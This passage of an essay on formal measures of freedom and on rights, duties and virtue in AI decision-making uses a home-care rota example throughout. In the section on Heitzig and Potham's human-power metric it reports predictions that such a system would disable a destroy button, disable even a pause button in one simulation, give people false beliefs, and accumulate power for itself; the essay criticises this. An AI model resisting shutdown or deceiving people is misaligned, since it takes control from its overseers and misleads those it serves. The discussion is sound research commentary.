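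Counting also treats near-copies as full options. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) recount Pattanaik and Xu's own example of someone who can already travel in a blue car and is then offered a red one. The problem comes from the independence axiom. A train alone and a blue car alone offer equal freedom, so adding a red car to each makes "train or red car" equal to "blue car or red car", though most people would say the first offers more choice. Pattanaik and Xu later added a measure of how similar options are. Basteck and Lojkine instead treat two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. This works only if the designer decides which preferences are possible, since somebody might care about the colour of a car.

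Basteck and Lojkine also connect freedom with the Pareto principle. They compare rules under which nobody gains by misreporting what they want, and define a person's menu as everything she could get by changing her own report. If any outcome could be somebody's favourite, one such rule is Pareto-better than another exactly when everyone's menu includes all the options they have under the other rule and someone's menu includes more. Merely counting options can go against a person's interests, because the longer menu may leave out what she wants. If Ana wants an evening visit, she is worse off with a menu of morning and noon than with a menu of evening alone.

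### Who closed the options off

Libertarians also care why an option is missing. In the lecture slides *Freedom*, Ryan (2012) points out that such rankings take the available options as given and so ignore "negative freedoms". Ana may be stuck at home because she has arthritis or because someone has locked her door, but only the second is interference by another person.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a simple measure of negative freedom:

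freedom = F ÷ (F + U)

F is the number of actions a person is free to perform, and U is the number that other people prevent. Suppose Ana can do four things on Saturday, a carer who locks the front door prevents two more, and arthritis rules out another four. Her score, F/(F + U), is 4/6, because U doesn't include the actions ruled out by arthritis. Unlocking the door raises it to 6/6. But someone who can do only one thing also scores 1 if nobody prevents them from doing anything else.

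Ian Carter, another philosopher who wants to measure freedom, objects to counting actions one at a time. If the agency fines Ana $50 for visiting her sister, she can still make the visit or keep her $50, but she can't do both. Carter therefore counts the combinations of actions a person could perform. Critics such as Charles Taylor object that any count ignores how important the actions are. A dictatorship with few cars has few traffic lights, so it may stop people less often than a democracy does, but these critics don't think its citizens are freer. Carter replies that weighting actions by their importance would measure the value of particular freedoms instead of the amount of freedom. He also thinks freedom has a value beyond that of any particular option, partly because we don't know what we will want later.

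Even these measures don't fit Nozick's view, because they count restrictions he considers rightful as losses of freedom. If Ana tried to use Ben's hours, the agency would stop her, so Ben's ownership of them reduces her negative freedom. Steiner, a left-libertarian, accepts this and holds that transferring a possession moves freedom from one person to another without creating any.

### Capabilities

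Amartya Sen's capability approach measures what people are actually able to do and be. He calls these doings and beings functionings, and they include eating well, getting about and seeing friends. Equal resources can leave people with very unequal capabilities. For example, if Ana needs eight hours of help to live as Ben does with two, giving them the same number of hours can leave Ana able to do much less.

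London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn this approach, as Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it, into a model of how AI systems can help people. A person's functionings are

b = f(x; s, c)

where x is her resources, s the conditions of her society, c her own characteristics and f the way she uses what she has. Her freedom Q is the set of all the b she could reach by choosing x and f. Her real freedom Q* is the part of Q in which she reaches a minimum level of every fundamental capability, such as bodily health, affiliation and play. An AI system may not do anything that leaves a person with no option in Q* if she had one before.

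Suppose Ana's minimum is a hot meal every day, two baths a week and one outing, and four hours of help are just enough for all three. Cutting her help from six hours to two would violate the condition, but cutting it to four would not, even though she would lose much of her choice. London and Heidari deliberately keep the condition weak because people may reasonably trade some options for something else. They separately require respect for the life plan a person has chosen.

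Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, London and Heidari decline to put everything a person values on one scale, so their model ranks only some pairs of lives. They offer the model as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and say they don't currently intend anyone to automate it.

Measuring the size of a person's capability set gives a number for their freedom. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) discusses a proposal by Xu to use the set's volume. If Ana could reach any combination of up to four outings and two visits from friends, the volume would be an area of 4 × 2 = 8, the same as if she could reach up to two outings and four visits. The measure is therefore too rigid for someone who cares much more about company than about going out.

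### The chance of attaining a goal

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give an AI system a measure of human freedom to raise. The formulas here follow their revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). They treat a goal as a set of states of the world in which someone would have what they want. The system never guesses which goal a person really has. It has a model of how she would behave if she had a given goal, including her likely mistakes, and works out her prospects for each possible goal g in turn:

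- C(g) = 1 if the goal is already attained
- C(g) = 0 if everything ends without it
- otherwise C(g) = γ × the average of C(g) over the possible next states

The discount γ is a little below 1. If Ana has an 80 percent chance of reaching her sister's house in two steps and γ is 0.99, then C is 0.8 × 0.99², or about 0.78. The formula is based on six axioms. The main ones are that only the probabilities of different courses of events matter, that a goal nobody can reach scores 0, and that today's value depends on the range of tomorrow's values. The axioms allow several formulas, and Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest, which they call a pragmatic choice.

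### Individual power in bits

The next step combines all the goals into one number for the person:

I = log₂(C(g₁)^ζ + C(g₂)^ζ + … )

The axioms determine nearly all of the formula for power. Heitzig and Potham require that all goals be treated alike, that more capability always mean more power, that goals equally attainable in two situations not affect the comparison, and that unattainable goals add nothing. Power must then depend on a sum with one term per goal. They also want the system to prefer reliability, so shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise power. If, in addition, delaying every goal equally never changes the ranking, each term must be the capability C for that goal raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1. Finally, power over two unrelated parts of life should add up, so the formula must take the logarithm of the sum.

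The reliability parameter ζ can be chosen freely, and they favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. If Ana can bring about any of k outcomes at will, her power is log₂ k. If chance picks one of the k outcomes whatever she does, ζ = 2 makes her power −log₂ k.

Suppose there are four places Ana might want to go on Saturday.

| Ana's situation | Sum of the squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
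| She can reach whichever place she wants, for certain | 4 × 1 | 2 bits |
| She can reach whichever she wants with probability one half | 4 × ¼ | 0 bits |
| She can reach one place for certain and never the others | 1 | 0 bits |
| The driver picks a place at random | 4 × ¹⁄₁₆ | −2 bits |

(Strictly, the axioms also require a goal that is already met in the present state, which keeps power from falling below 0. The table leaves it out, as Heitzig and Potham do in some of their own examples.)

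When every goal is either certain or impossible, the formula ranks situations as Pattanaik and Xu do, by counting options. It can also handle unreliable options, but it still counts near-identical goals separately, a distortion that Heitzig and Potham acknowledge.

### Adding up over people, time and chance

For a group, the formula is

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ))

The parameter ξ governs how much inequality matters. Three axioms make P depend on a sum over people: anonymity, independence from unaffected people, and a requirement that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. The exponential form follows from the rule about equal delays and either of two further axioms. The first is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. The second is that some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.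 The outer logarithm again comes from requiring power to add up across unrelated parts of life, though only for a single person.

For example, when ξ is 1, the sum for two people with 2 bits each is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so P is 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has 0, the total number of bits is the same, but the sum is ¹⁄₁₆ + 1 and P is about −0.09. Giving the person with 4 bits unlimited power would raise P only to 0.

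With ξ = 1, therefore, taking one person's last bit of choice never raises P if only one other person gains and that person already has at least 1 bit. But P rises if two others each go from 1 bit to more than 2. To protect the last bit against gains to k people who start with 1 bit each, ξ must be at least log₂(k + 1), which is about 20 for a million people. Nozick's constraints, by contrast, would protect Ben however many people stood to gain. As ξ grows, the ranking comes closer to leximin applied to power.

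Power must also be added up over time:

T = −log₂(2^(−ηP₀) + γᵣ·2^(−ηP₁) + γᵣ²·2^(−ηP₂) + … )

P₀ is aggregate power now, P₁ is aggregate power at the next step, and so on, while γᵣ is the system's own discount factor. The axioms allow three forms, a plain discounted sum and two exponential ones. Heitzig and Potham choose the one that favours steady power over time (η > 0). With η = 1 and γᵣ = 0.9, 2 bits of power in each of two periods scores 1.07, while 3 bits followed by 1 bit scores 0.80.

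For uncertain futures, the axioms again leave three forms, and they choose the cautious one:

L = −log₂(average of 2^(−ρT))

With ρ = 1, an even chance of T = 3 or T = 1 is worth about 1.68, less than a guaranteed 2. The requirement to favour fairness over time and avoid risk is therefore the designers' choice.

Finally, the system doesn't simply take the action with the highest score. It picks each action a with probability proportional to

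2^(βQ(a))

where Q(a) is the long-term power to expect after a. If β is 5, an action that is one bit better than another is 32 times as likely. The reason for this "soft" choice is that the metric almost certainly leaves out some aspect of power, and a system that maximised it without restraint might sacrifice whatever was missing. But softness has its own cost. If there are 32 actions that are each one bit worse than the best, the system picks one of them half the time.

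### What such a system would do

An older measure, "empowerment", which the computer scientist Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, uses no goals. It is the largest amount of information, also in bits, that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. If a person can reliably bring about k outcomes, both measures equal log₂ k. The two differ when people make mistakes or rely on what they expect others to do, because empowerment doesn't account for either.

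| Situation | Maximising empowerment | Raising the human power metric |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides how many options to offer | As many as possible | A limited number, fewer for people who make more mistakes |
| Someone gives a command that may be a slip | No reason to ask for confirmation | Asks, then obeys |
| The system could bind itself to a plan | No reason to | Commits, so that people can plan around it |
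| People follow a helpful social norm | Ignores it | Tends to follow it |

Heitzig and Potham derive the first three of these predictions from toy models and offer the last as a hypothesis. In one model, a person gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time and γ is 0.99. If the system obeys at once, each goal has a C of 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly, because the person may make a mistake when confirming a correct command.

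Other predictions are less welcome. The system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. In a simulation where the system raises someone's power from 90 bits to 100, it disables even the pause button once the chance of someone pressing it passes about one in eleven per step. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, or gain more power for itself than for anyone else while doing research on their behalf. Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether these behaviors are undesirable, since the system would engage in them only when they raise human power as the metric measures it. Their view seems too relaxed about the destroy button, because a machine's owner should be able to scrap it without first proving that people will have more options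 afterwards.

Only the 2025 version reports an experiment. One simulated person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot did not know this and counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn to help someone without knowing their goal. Because the experiment included only one person, it could not test how the system divides power among people, which is the most contentious part of the theory.

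Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to make the design fail, and warn that a convenient but inaccurate model of the world could lead to wishful thinking. They don't measure how much people can affect one another's power. Basteck and Lojkine do, by counting the different outcomes one person could cause for another by changing her own request. They study methods that give each person one item efficiently and that no group can manipulate. With four or more people, no such method can both give everyone a chance of completely free choice and minimize each person's power over any other.

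### How libertarian is it?

The metric gives a system some reason to ask for Ben's consent. If the system waits for his decision about the six spare hours, he can attain either of two goals, keeping them or giving them away, which is worth 1 bit. If the system takes them whatever he says, he can attain only one, which is worth 0 bits. The metric can therefore separate E from C if it is applied at the moment before the transfer, even though everybody has the same hours afterwards in both cases.

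But the metric doesn't take into account that the decision is Ben's. Suppose Ben has 4 bits of power in the rest of his life, Cleo has 1, and ξ is 1. If Ben decides about the hours, he has 5 bits and Cleo has 1, so P is about 0.91. If Cleo decides, he has 4 bits and she has 2, so P is about 1.68. The system would therefore give Cleo the decision, although Ben paid for the hours and she did not. Anonymity rules out any reference to who is entitled to what, and the preference for equality then gives the decision to whoever has less power.

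In the 2025 version, this preference is strong enough that an extra option is worth about four times as much to a person with half as many options as someone else, at least when both have plenty. Few libertarians would accept a rule that moves options between people on such terms. The rule fits positive freedom, the ability to do what one wants, much better than it fits Nozick's view, and Heitzig and Potham cite Sen's capability approach as their inspiration.

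A designer could move closer to Nozick by using the metric only as a limit on what the system may do. In one version that Heitzig and Potham sketch, the system may help its user if long-term aggregate power doesn't fall. It could still take Ben's decision away whenever Cleo gained enough power to make up for the loss, so a libertarian would need a separate limit for each person, along with a record of who owns what.

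### When nobody knows what people want

Even a libertarian might use the metric for choices that involve nobody's property. The case for it is strongest when people's goals are unknown to the system. Heitzig and Potham argue that goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour. To use the metric, a system needs a model of how the world works and of how people would behave if they had a given goal, but it doesn't need information about their actual goals.

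Basteck and Lojkine provide some support for this. If every order of preference is equally likely, a person with a larger menu is more likely to get something she ranks highly. With three possible visit times, a menu of two includes Ana's favourite with probability 2/3, and a menu of one includes it with probability 1/3. Counting options is therefore a sensible rule when we know nothing about her preferences, although it looked crude when we knew that she wanted the evening.

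Usually the system knows a little about what a person wants. Suppose it is 70 percent sure that Ana wants to go to church on Saturday. It can book a car to the church, which is certain to come, or keep a car on call that can take her to any of the four places with probability 0.9. The booking scores 0 bits on the metric and the car on call scores about 1.7. The car on call also gives her a better chance of getting what she wants, 90 percent against 70 percent for the booking. Once the system is more than 90 percent sure about church, the booking serves her better, but the car on call still scores higher. And if Ana has said that she can't stand one of the other places, being able to go there still counts as much as being able to go to church.

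Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way, in which the system starts by giving all goals equal weight, then gives more to some as it learns what a person wants. The designer sets how quickly the system learns and forgets, so that Ana can still change her mind.

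## Rights, duties, objections and character: Kantian, contractualist and virtue ethics beside libertarian constraints

A system that raises human power will still take a decision away from Ben if other people gain enough power as a result. Libertarians want a rule that holds no matter how much others would gain. Many followers of Immanuel Kant want one too, because Kant held that some duties bind us whatever the results. A designer who uses such a rule has to fit it into a function meant to compare results.

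### Forbidden actions

The simplest method is to give every forbidden action the worst possible score. Kanwal and colleagues do this in their formula for rule-based ethics, which in the notation of the hours example is

F(x) = W(u(x)) if x breaks no rule, and −∞ if it breaks one

If a rule forbids the system to move Ben's hours without his consent, B, C and D score −∞, which again leaves only A and E. Adding any finite number to −∞ leaves it unchanged, so no amount of help for Ana and Cleo can make up for breaking the rule. The rule also saves computing time, because a planner can discard forbidden plans without working out their consequences.

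The drawback is that taking one hour from Ben scores −∞ and so does taking all eight, so a system that can't avoid breaking a rule has no reason to keep the damage small. If the agency has accidentally promised the same carer to both Ana and Cleo at nine on Monday, for example, every possible rota breaks a promise. Kanwal and colleagues note that the set of permitted plans shrinks as a planner considers more people and looks further ahead, and may end up empty. The designer then needs a fallback, such as choosing the breach that does least harm, which means weighing breaches against one another after all.

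A finite penalty avoids the problem but lets a large enough gain in well-being override the right. With only three clients, a penalty above 3 has the same effect as a ban. But suppose the agency grows, and six of Ben's hours would let a nurse teach 40 other clients to manage their own medication, adding 0.1 to each one's well-being. The gain is 4, so a penalty of 3.5 no longer protects him. His contract and the penalty are unchanged, and he loses his protection only because the agency took on more clients.

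### One violation to prevent five

Even an infinite penalty on violations doesn't settle whose violations should count. Suppose a faulty system at another agency is about to take paid-for hours from five of its clients. The only engineer who can stop it is at home looking after her mother, and she can leave only if Ben's six spare hours go to her mother. Nobody can reach Ben to ask for his consent. If the system at Ben's agency takes his hours anyway, it will commit one violation and prevent the other system from committing five.

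A system that minimises the number of violations takes the hours. Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) illustrates the objection with a starker case, in which someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. If rights are side constraints, you may not kill the one, even though more people then die.

This can look perverse, since anyone who cares about rights presumably wants fewer violations. Nozick's defenders can answer that the five clients have claims against the other agency, while Ben has a claim against this one and is the only person this system would be using. There is also a practical argument that a system allowed to break a rule to prevent five breaches may be wrong about the five, and anyone who wants Ben's hours only has to convince it that something worse is coming. This argument gets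 weaker as predictions improve, and the constraint gets harder to accept as five violations become five million. Deontologists who are not absolutists let the constraint give way at some point, which again gives breaking it a finite weight, though a very large one.

### Duties rewritten as goals

Some philosophers think a designer can keep the constraint and still maximise something. Brown quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to count whatever features of an action matter under a theory among the action's consequences. A broken promise then becomes a bad consequence, and if the duty to keep promises is absolute, no good can outweigh it. Douglas Portmore adds that the resulting goals usually have to be agent-relative, and perhaps relative to a time as well.

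The engineer's case shows why both are needed. In the table, the threat comes either from the other agency's system or from a faulty update that will make this agency's own system take hours from five clients next week.

| What the system counts | Source of the threat | If it takes Ben's hours | If it leaves them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations by anyone | Other system | 1 | 5 | Take them |
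| Its own violations, at any time | Other system | 1 | 0 | Leave them |
| Its own violations, at any time | Its own update | 1 | 5 | Take them |
| Its own violations now | Its own update | 1 | 0 | Leave them |

An agent-relative goal is enough to represent a constraint when breaking the constraint would prevent only other people's violations. When breaking it would prevent the system's own later violations, the goal must also refer to the present. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, thinks deontologists should accept this, and holds that an agent ought not to lie now even if lying now is the only way to avoid telling five equally wrong lies later.

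The rewritten goal copies the verdicts but can lose the reason for them. Under it, the system leaves Ben's hours alone to avoid committing a violation, whereas Ben would say the reason is that the hours are his. The difference matters in practice because a system that counts only its own violations could get another program to take the hours. A designer would have to count the violations the system arranges as well as those it commits, and decide how indirect an arrangement can be before it stops counting.

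Brown also proves that the rewriting has limits. He calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are the ones at the top. This is equivalent to three conditions together:

- Agent neutrality: which outcomes it is right to choose does not depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right option.
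- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in some choice, y is never right when x is available.

If a theory breaks any of these conditions, no single ranking puts exactly the options it permits at the top of every choice. Side constraints break agent neutrality. If the only options are a world where I violate a right and a world where you do, I ought to choose the world where you do, and you ought to choose the world where I do. Absolute duties that can conflict, like the two promises about the carer, break the condition on dilemmas.

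Dominance fails in less obvious cases. Suppose an option is good enough if its total well-being is at least 80 percent of the best available. If the options have totals of 100, 80 and 120, the option with 100 is acceptable and the one with 80 is not. If the 120 is replaced with 60, both are acceptable. A sensible rule about consent can have the same effect. Suppose the agency must ask Ben when it can reach him, may assume he agrees when it can't, and may always deliver what the contracts specify. When A is also an option, C is wrong if E is available and right if it isn't. No fixed scores for A and C produce both results. The designer can repair this case by recording whether anyone could have reached Ben, which splits C into two outcomes.

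Defenders of agent-relative goals reply that we can all share one goal the way two runners both aim to win. Brown answers that too many rankings then fit the theory equally well, because nobody's duties depend on whether one world is better relative to me than another is relative to you. He prefers to say that such theories give each of us a different thing to maximise. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues against Brown and Portmore that even agent-neutral consequentialism can include constraints, if it assesses states of the world from a first-person point of view. The dispute matters less to a designer than it might seem to. Each system can still maximise a number of its own, but the systems and the public cannot all use a single number to measure how good an outcome is.

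### When a violation is only possible

The examples so far assume that the system can identify which actions break a rule. In practice, the ledger may contain a forged gift, or the agency may have sent Ben's invoice to the wrong person. According to *Duty and Doubt*, consequentialists can use standard decision theory to handle such uncertainty, while deontologists have offered no systematic account of how to handle it.

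Scoring a broken rule as minus infinity works badly when outcomes are uncertain. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a rule has an expected score of −∞, the same as an action that certainly breaks it. Almost everything a home-help agency does carries some chance of breaking a rule, so the system would have no basis for choosing between careful work and theft. Penalising only actions that are certain to break a rule is no better, because almost nothing is certain and the penalty would hardly ever apply.

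The obvious compromise is a threshold. Suppose the system may act whenever the chance of a violation is at most 1 percent. Over 100 independent actions at that limit, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To keep the total at 1 percent, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.01 percent. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) discusses a related proposal to ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. An absolutist could then ignore a one-in-a-million chance of breaching one, but such chances still add up in a system that acts millions of times.

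Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, turned the problem into an argument against absolute prohibitions. In their case, which Tarsney retells, two skiers on different paths will each set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. Under his moral theory, he ought to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others and never kill an innocent person, but he can't be sure whether either skier is innocent. Suppose the theory permits a 10 percent risk of killing an innocent person, and each skier has an independent 9 percent chance of being innocent. The marksman then ought to shoot the skier on the left and ought to shoot the skier on the right, but he ought not to shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is about 17 percent.

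Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individuals, not sums of people. On this view, each skier has a claim not to be killed on weak evidence, and the marksman respects that claim in both cases. The two skiers do not form a further person who could complain about the 17 percent.

Critics also ask why the threshold should be one number and not another. Tarsney answers with stochastic dominance, the principle that one shouldn't choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. He imagines someone with a ticket to a game, worth 20 to them, who may have promised to help a friend paint her house, worth 5. Keeping a promise counts as +∞ and breaking one as −∞. If the chance that they promised is 50 percent, both options have a 50 percent chance of being worth at least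 20. But painting is certain to be worth at least 5 and has a 50 percent chance of being worth +∞, so it is the only reasonable choice. At 49 percent, the game is more likely to be worth at least 20, so stochastic dominance no longer rules it out.

This gives the threshold a principled basis, and the argument works equally well with large finite values, such as +9001 and −9001, as with infinite ones. But it requires two assumptions: keeping the rule is better than any ordinary gain, and breaking it is worse than any ordinary loss. The first is odd for a rule against taking things, since leaving Ben's hours alone is normal behaviour and scores 1.75. Taking them scores 2.75 if he agreed and −∞ if he didn't. Dominance therefore forbids taking them only when the violation is certain, because otherwise taking them has some chance of scoring 2.75, which leaving them never has. Tarsney says that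 either assumption is enough on its own if a person is also unsure about the value of all their options for unrelated reasons, and that the threshold can then fall close to zero. He also accepts that 50 percent looks far too lax for a judge who may be punishing an innocent person, and leaves room for stricter rules on other grounds.

In the case of the two skiers, Tarsney argues that the marksman faces two choices and should assess each one separately, even if he can hit both skiers with one bullet. But if one bullet for both is the only shot available, the marksman faces a single choice with a 17 percent risk and may not fire, although he would be allowed to fire the same shot if he could also shoot each skier separately. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive but accepts it as a drawback of his view. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, offers an alternative to views that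 make moral restrictions interact with probabilities in this way.

How a software system's actions divide into separate choices depends on how it is programmed. A system that saves its rota changes one by one may meet a risk threshold that it would fail if it saved them overnight as a batch. Limiting the total risk to each client over a year avoids this problem. If the chance of wrongly taking Ben's hours must stay below 1 percent a year, and the system makes one decision about them a week, each decision may carry a risk of about 0.02 percent. A yearly limit fits the view that constraints protect individuals, and it prevents small risks to the same person from accumulating unchecked. Risks still add up across people, however. With 1,000 clients at the limit, the agency should expect to wrong ten of them every year, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

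### Kantian duties and fairness metrics

The same formula can represent libertarian rights and Kantian duties, but they forbid different things. Ben can waive a libertarian right by agreeing. Kant's duty to treat humanity as an end also applies to how Ben treats himself, so Ben's agreement may not be enough. If Ben signs away even the two hours he needs because he thinks he is worthless, a libertarian system treats the transfer as valid, while a Kantian would want someone to talk to him first. Kant also requires us to help others. A libertarian has no complaint about option A, but a Kantian can say that somebody ought to help Ana, even if the system may not take Ben's hours to do it.

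Kant's formula of universal law tests the principle behind an act by asking whether everyone could act on it. A false promise to repay a loan fails, because if everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them. A computer would need the principle as well as the act to run this test, because the same transfer of hours can follow from many principles. Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, focus instead on the formula of humanity and look for fairness measures that fit it.

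They divide the usual measures into two groups. One group depends on a model's errors. For example, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval whatever their sex or ethnicity. Mougan and Brand call these measures utilitarian because they concern consequences, and say that 12 of the 14 group measures in one survey are of this kind. They consider measures based on the model's decisions more Kantian:

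- Demographic parity: the model approves the same share of each group.
- Counterfactual fairness: the decision would be the same if the person had belonged to another group.
- Individual fairness: the model treats similar people similarly.

Individual fairness requires d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × d(x, x′), where f(x) is the decision about person x, d measures how different two decisions or two people are, and L is a constant. Decision-based measures have a practical advantage because they don't require knowing whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid, which nobody can observe.

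The division doesn't fit Kant very well. Suppose 80 of 100 older applicants and 50 of 100 younger ones would repay a loan, and a perfect model approves exactly those people. It satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity. To reach parity at 65 approvals each, the bank must refuse 15 older people who would have repaid and lend to 15 younger people who wouldn't. Those 15 older people could fairly complain that the bank is using them to meet a quota. Mougan and Brand share some of this worry. They say fairness should mean more than meeting a quota and should consider how each attribute contributes to a decision. The error-based measures are also only loosely utilitarian, because equal opportunity compares groups and doesn't maximise any total.

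Individual fairness seems closest to what they want, but it requires a moral judgement in choosing d, the measure of how different two applicants are. In their example, a Black couple in North Carolina with high credit scores and large savings was refused a mortgage because one of them was a contract worker. If d treats contract work as a big difference between applicants, the refusal satisfies individual fairness.

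All three decision-based measures also fail to capture the duty to help. A home-help agency that turns everyone away satisfies all three measures because it treats every group and every individual identically. The measures don't record consent either, so they can't distinguish C from E.

### Teaching a system reasons

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, Dargasz (2025) removes duties from the reward entirely. A simulated robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It might knock people off the bridge into the river, and anyone in the water will drown unless the robot rescues them.

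The robot derives its duties from default rules, which hold unless a more important rule overrides them. One rule forbids the robot from pushing anybody on the bridge into the water, and another requires it to rescue anybody who is in the water. If it can't obey both, a priority order determines which one it follows. The ban on pushing works as a shield that blocks dangerous moves before the robot makes them. For rescues, a separately trained network takes over from the delivery task.

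The robot has to learn the rules. If it has no rule yet that treats a drowning person as a reason to act, it continues its delivery. A "moral judge" then sends feedback that the robot had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the rule. In the tests, the judge is a simple program standing in for the people affected. Dargasz reports that the prototype learned its reasons this way and acted on them, but that the experiments revealed limitations in the design.

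In the hours example, one rule could forbid moving Ben's hours without his consent, and another could require the system to seek help for Ana. If the rule protecting Ben has priority, the system can't move his hours unless he agrees, but the second rule gives it a reason to ask him. Unlike the −∞ formula, the priority order still gives an answer when duties conflict, and the agency can show Ben which reason the system acted on.

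The framework allows priorities that Nozick would reject. In one of Dargasz's examples, a robot ranks rescue above the ban on pushing, and pushes someone off the bridge to save someone else from drowning. Dargasz says the robot arguably reasons soundly, but Nozick would consider the push a plain violation of rights. The order is also fixed, so if rescue comes first, it comes first whether the robot would save one person or ten, and whether the rescue is nearly certain or has one chance in a hundred of succeeding. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities.

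### The strongest complaint

Mougan and Brand also report the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard's argument against adding up benefits. She holds that anything good must be good for somebody, so the sum of a benefit to me and a benefit to you may not be good for anyone. Contractualists take a similar view and ask whether a decision can be justified to each person separately.

Kanwal and colleagues express this as a worst case:

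T = the lowest value, over all persons v, of Σₜ γᵗ Uᵥ(t)

Uᵥ(t) is person v's well-being at time t, and γ is the discount on later times. The formula applies maximin to people's whole futures, so with a single period it gives the same ranking as maximin in the hours example, with C, D and E tied at the top.

A complaint isn't quite the same as a low level, because it also depends on what the person could have had instead. Write person i's complaint against option x as

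cᵢ(x) = (the most i would get under any available option) − uᵢ(x)

A complaint-based system chooses the option whose largest complaint is smallest. Suppose the options for Kim and Lee are (2, 9) and (3, 4). Maximin picks (3, 4), because the worse-off person gets 3 instead of 2. But Lee's complaint against (3, 4) is 5 units, while Kim's complaint against (2, 9) is only 1, so the complaint-based system picks (2, 9). Contractualists disagree about how much being badly off should strengthen a complaint, and the designer has to settle this before writing the formula.

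Neither rule adds complaints together. Suppose Ana would lose 0.5 under one option, and 1,000 people would each lose 0.1 under another. The utilitarian sum compares 0.5 with 100 and selects the option in which Ana loses. The complaints rule compares 0.5 with 0.1 and selects the other option, and it would do so even if a million people each lost 0.1. This seems right if the thousand each lose a little convenience, but much less so if they each lose a finger and Ana would lose a hand.

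T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), considers more than either formula. An act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People therefore judge general principles rather than single outcomes, and their objections can concern choice, fairness and responsibility as well as well-being. In the hours example, one principle would let an agency reassign spare hours without asking, and another would require it to ask first. Under the first, Ben can object that he could never rely on what he had paid for, even if he loses no well-being this week. Under the second, Ana can object only that she may have to wait a day for an answer. Ben's objection seems stronger, so the agency has to ask. Scanlon's test therefore separates E from C, which the worst-case formula scores equally. The case is closer if Ben can refuse,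 because Ana can then object that she may be left with two hours.

The minimum also ignores additional people whose claims tie with the strongest one. If a lifeboat can save either Kim alone or both Lee and Dora, somebody drowns either way, so the lowest value is the same. Scanlon argues that the second person in the larger group could reasonably reject a principle that treats these options equally, since it would give that person's life no weight. Leximin also favours saving two, because when the worst-off are tied it compares the next worst-off.

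Kanwal and colleagues suggest that a contractualist planner with limited computing power should consider few people and look far ahead. This makes computation easier, but it could leave out the person with the strongest objection. Grouping people has a similar effect. If the planner treats Ana and Ben as one unit in option A and scores them by their average of 0.625, the lowest value becomes Cleo's 0.5 instead of Ana's 0.25.

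A program could calculate complaints from well-being levels, but not whether a rejection is reasonable, because that requires a judgement about which objections deserve weight. People could make that judgement in advance for common cases, or the system could collect objections for a panel to decide on. In both cases, the formula would only organise people's judgements.

### Character without a score

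Virtue ethics fits least easily of all, because it starts from what a good person is like. Kanwal and colleagues represent it as a policy

a = π_θ(ω)

where ω is the situation, a is the action, and the parameters θ record dispositions learned from experience. The policy doesn't look ahead or score any outcome. This makes it fast, which suits emergencies, but it can go wrong in a situation unlike those it learned from.

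In the hours example, a policy trained on good care coordinators would probably ask Ben, and so reach E if he agrees. But the policy can't rank outcomes such as B and D, so it is not a welfare function. A designer could use the policy's probability for each action as a score. This would measure how typical the action is of the people the policy learned from, so a rare act of courage would score badly. A policy that looks no steps ahead also represents virtue poorly, since a prudent or generous person thinks about what will happen.

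Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this kind of approach deserves more attention. Rules, they say, break down in ambiguous or changing situations and do not build lasting habits, and a single reward combines different values into one number and hides the trade-offs. They define a virtue as a habit that persists when incentives, partners or contexts change. To develop such habits, they suggest that systems learn from imperfect but decent examples, keep a separate reward for each value, and stay close to a model of virtuous behaviour that people can update. They also want researchers to draw on other traditions, such as the Daoist idea of *wu-wei*, which might favour small, reversible actions.

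The most concrete part is a method that other researchers had already proposed, called affinity-based reinforcement learning. It maximises

J = (expected reward) − λ × L

where L is the average squared difference between the system's action probabilities and those of a "virtue prior", a template of virtuous behaviour. In a test based on the game *Papers, Please*, the system chose the virtuous action more often as λ rose, and approached the prior's frequency when λ was large.

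A small calculation shows what the formula does to honesty. Suppose a system reports missed visits either honestly or dishonestly, the prior is honest 90 percent of the time, and dishonesty earns g more in reward. If q is the probability of an honest report, the best choice is

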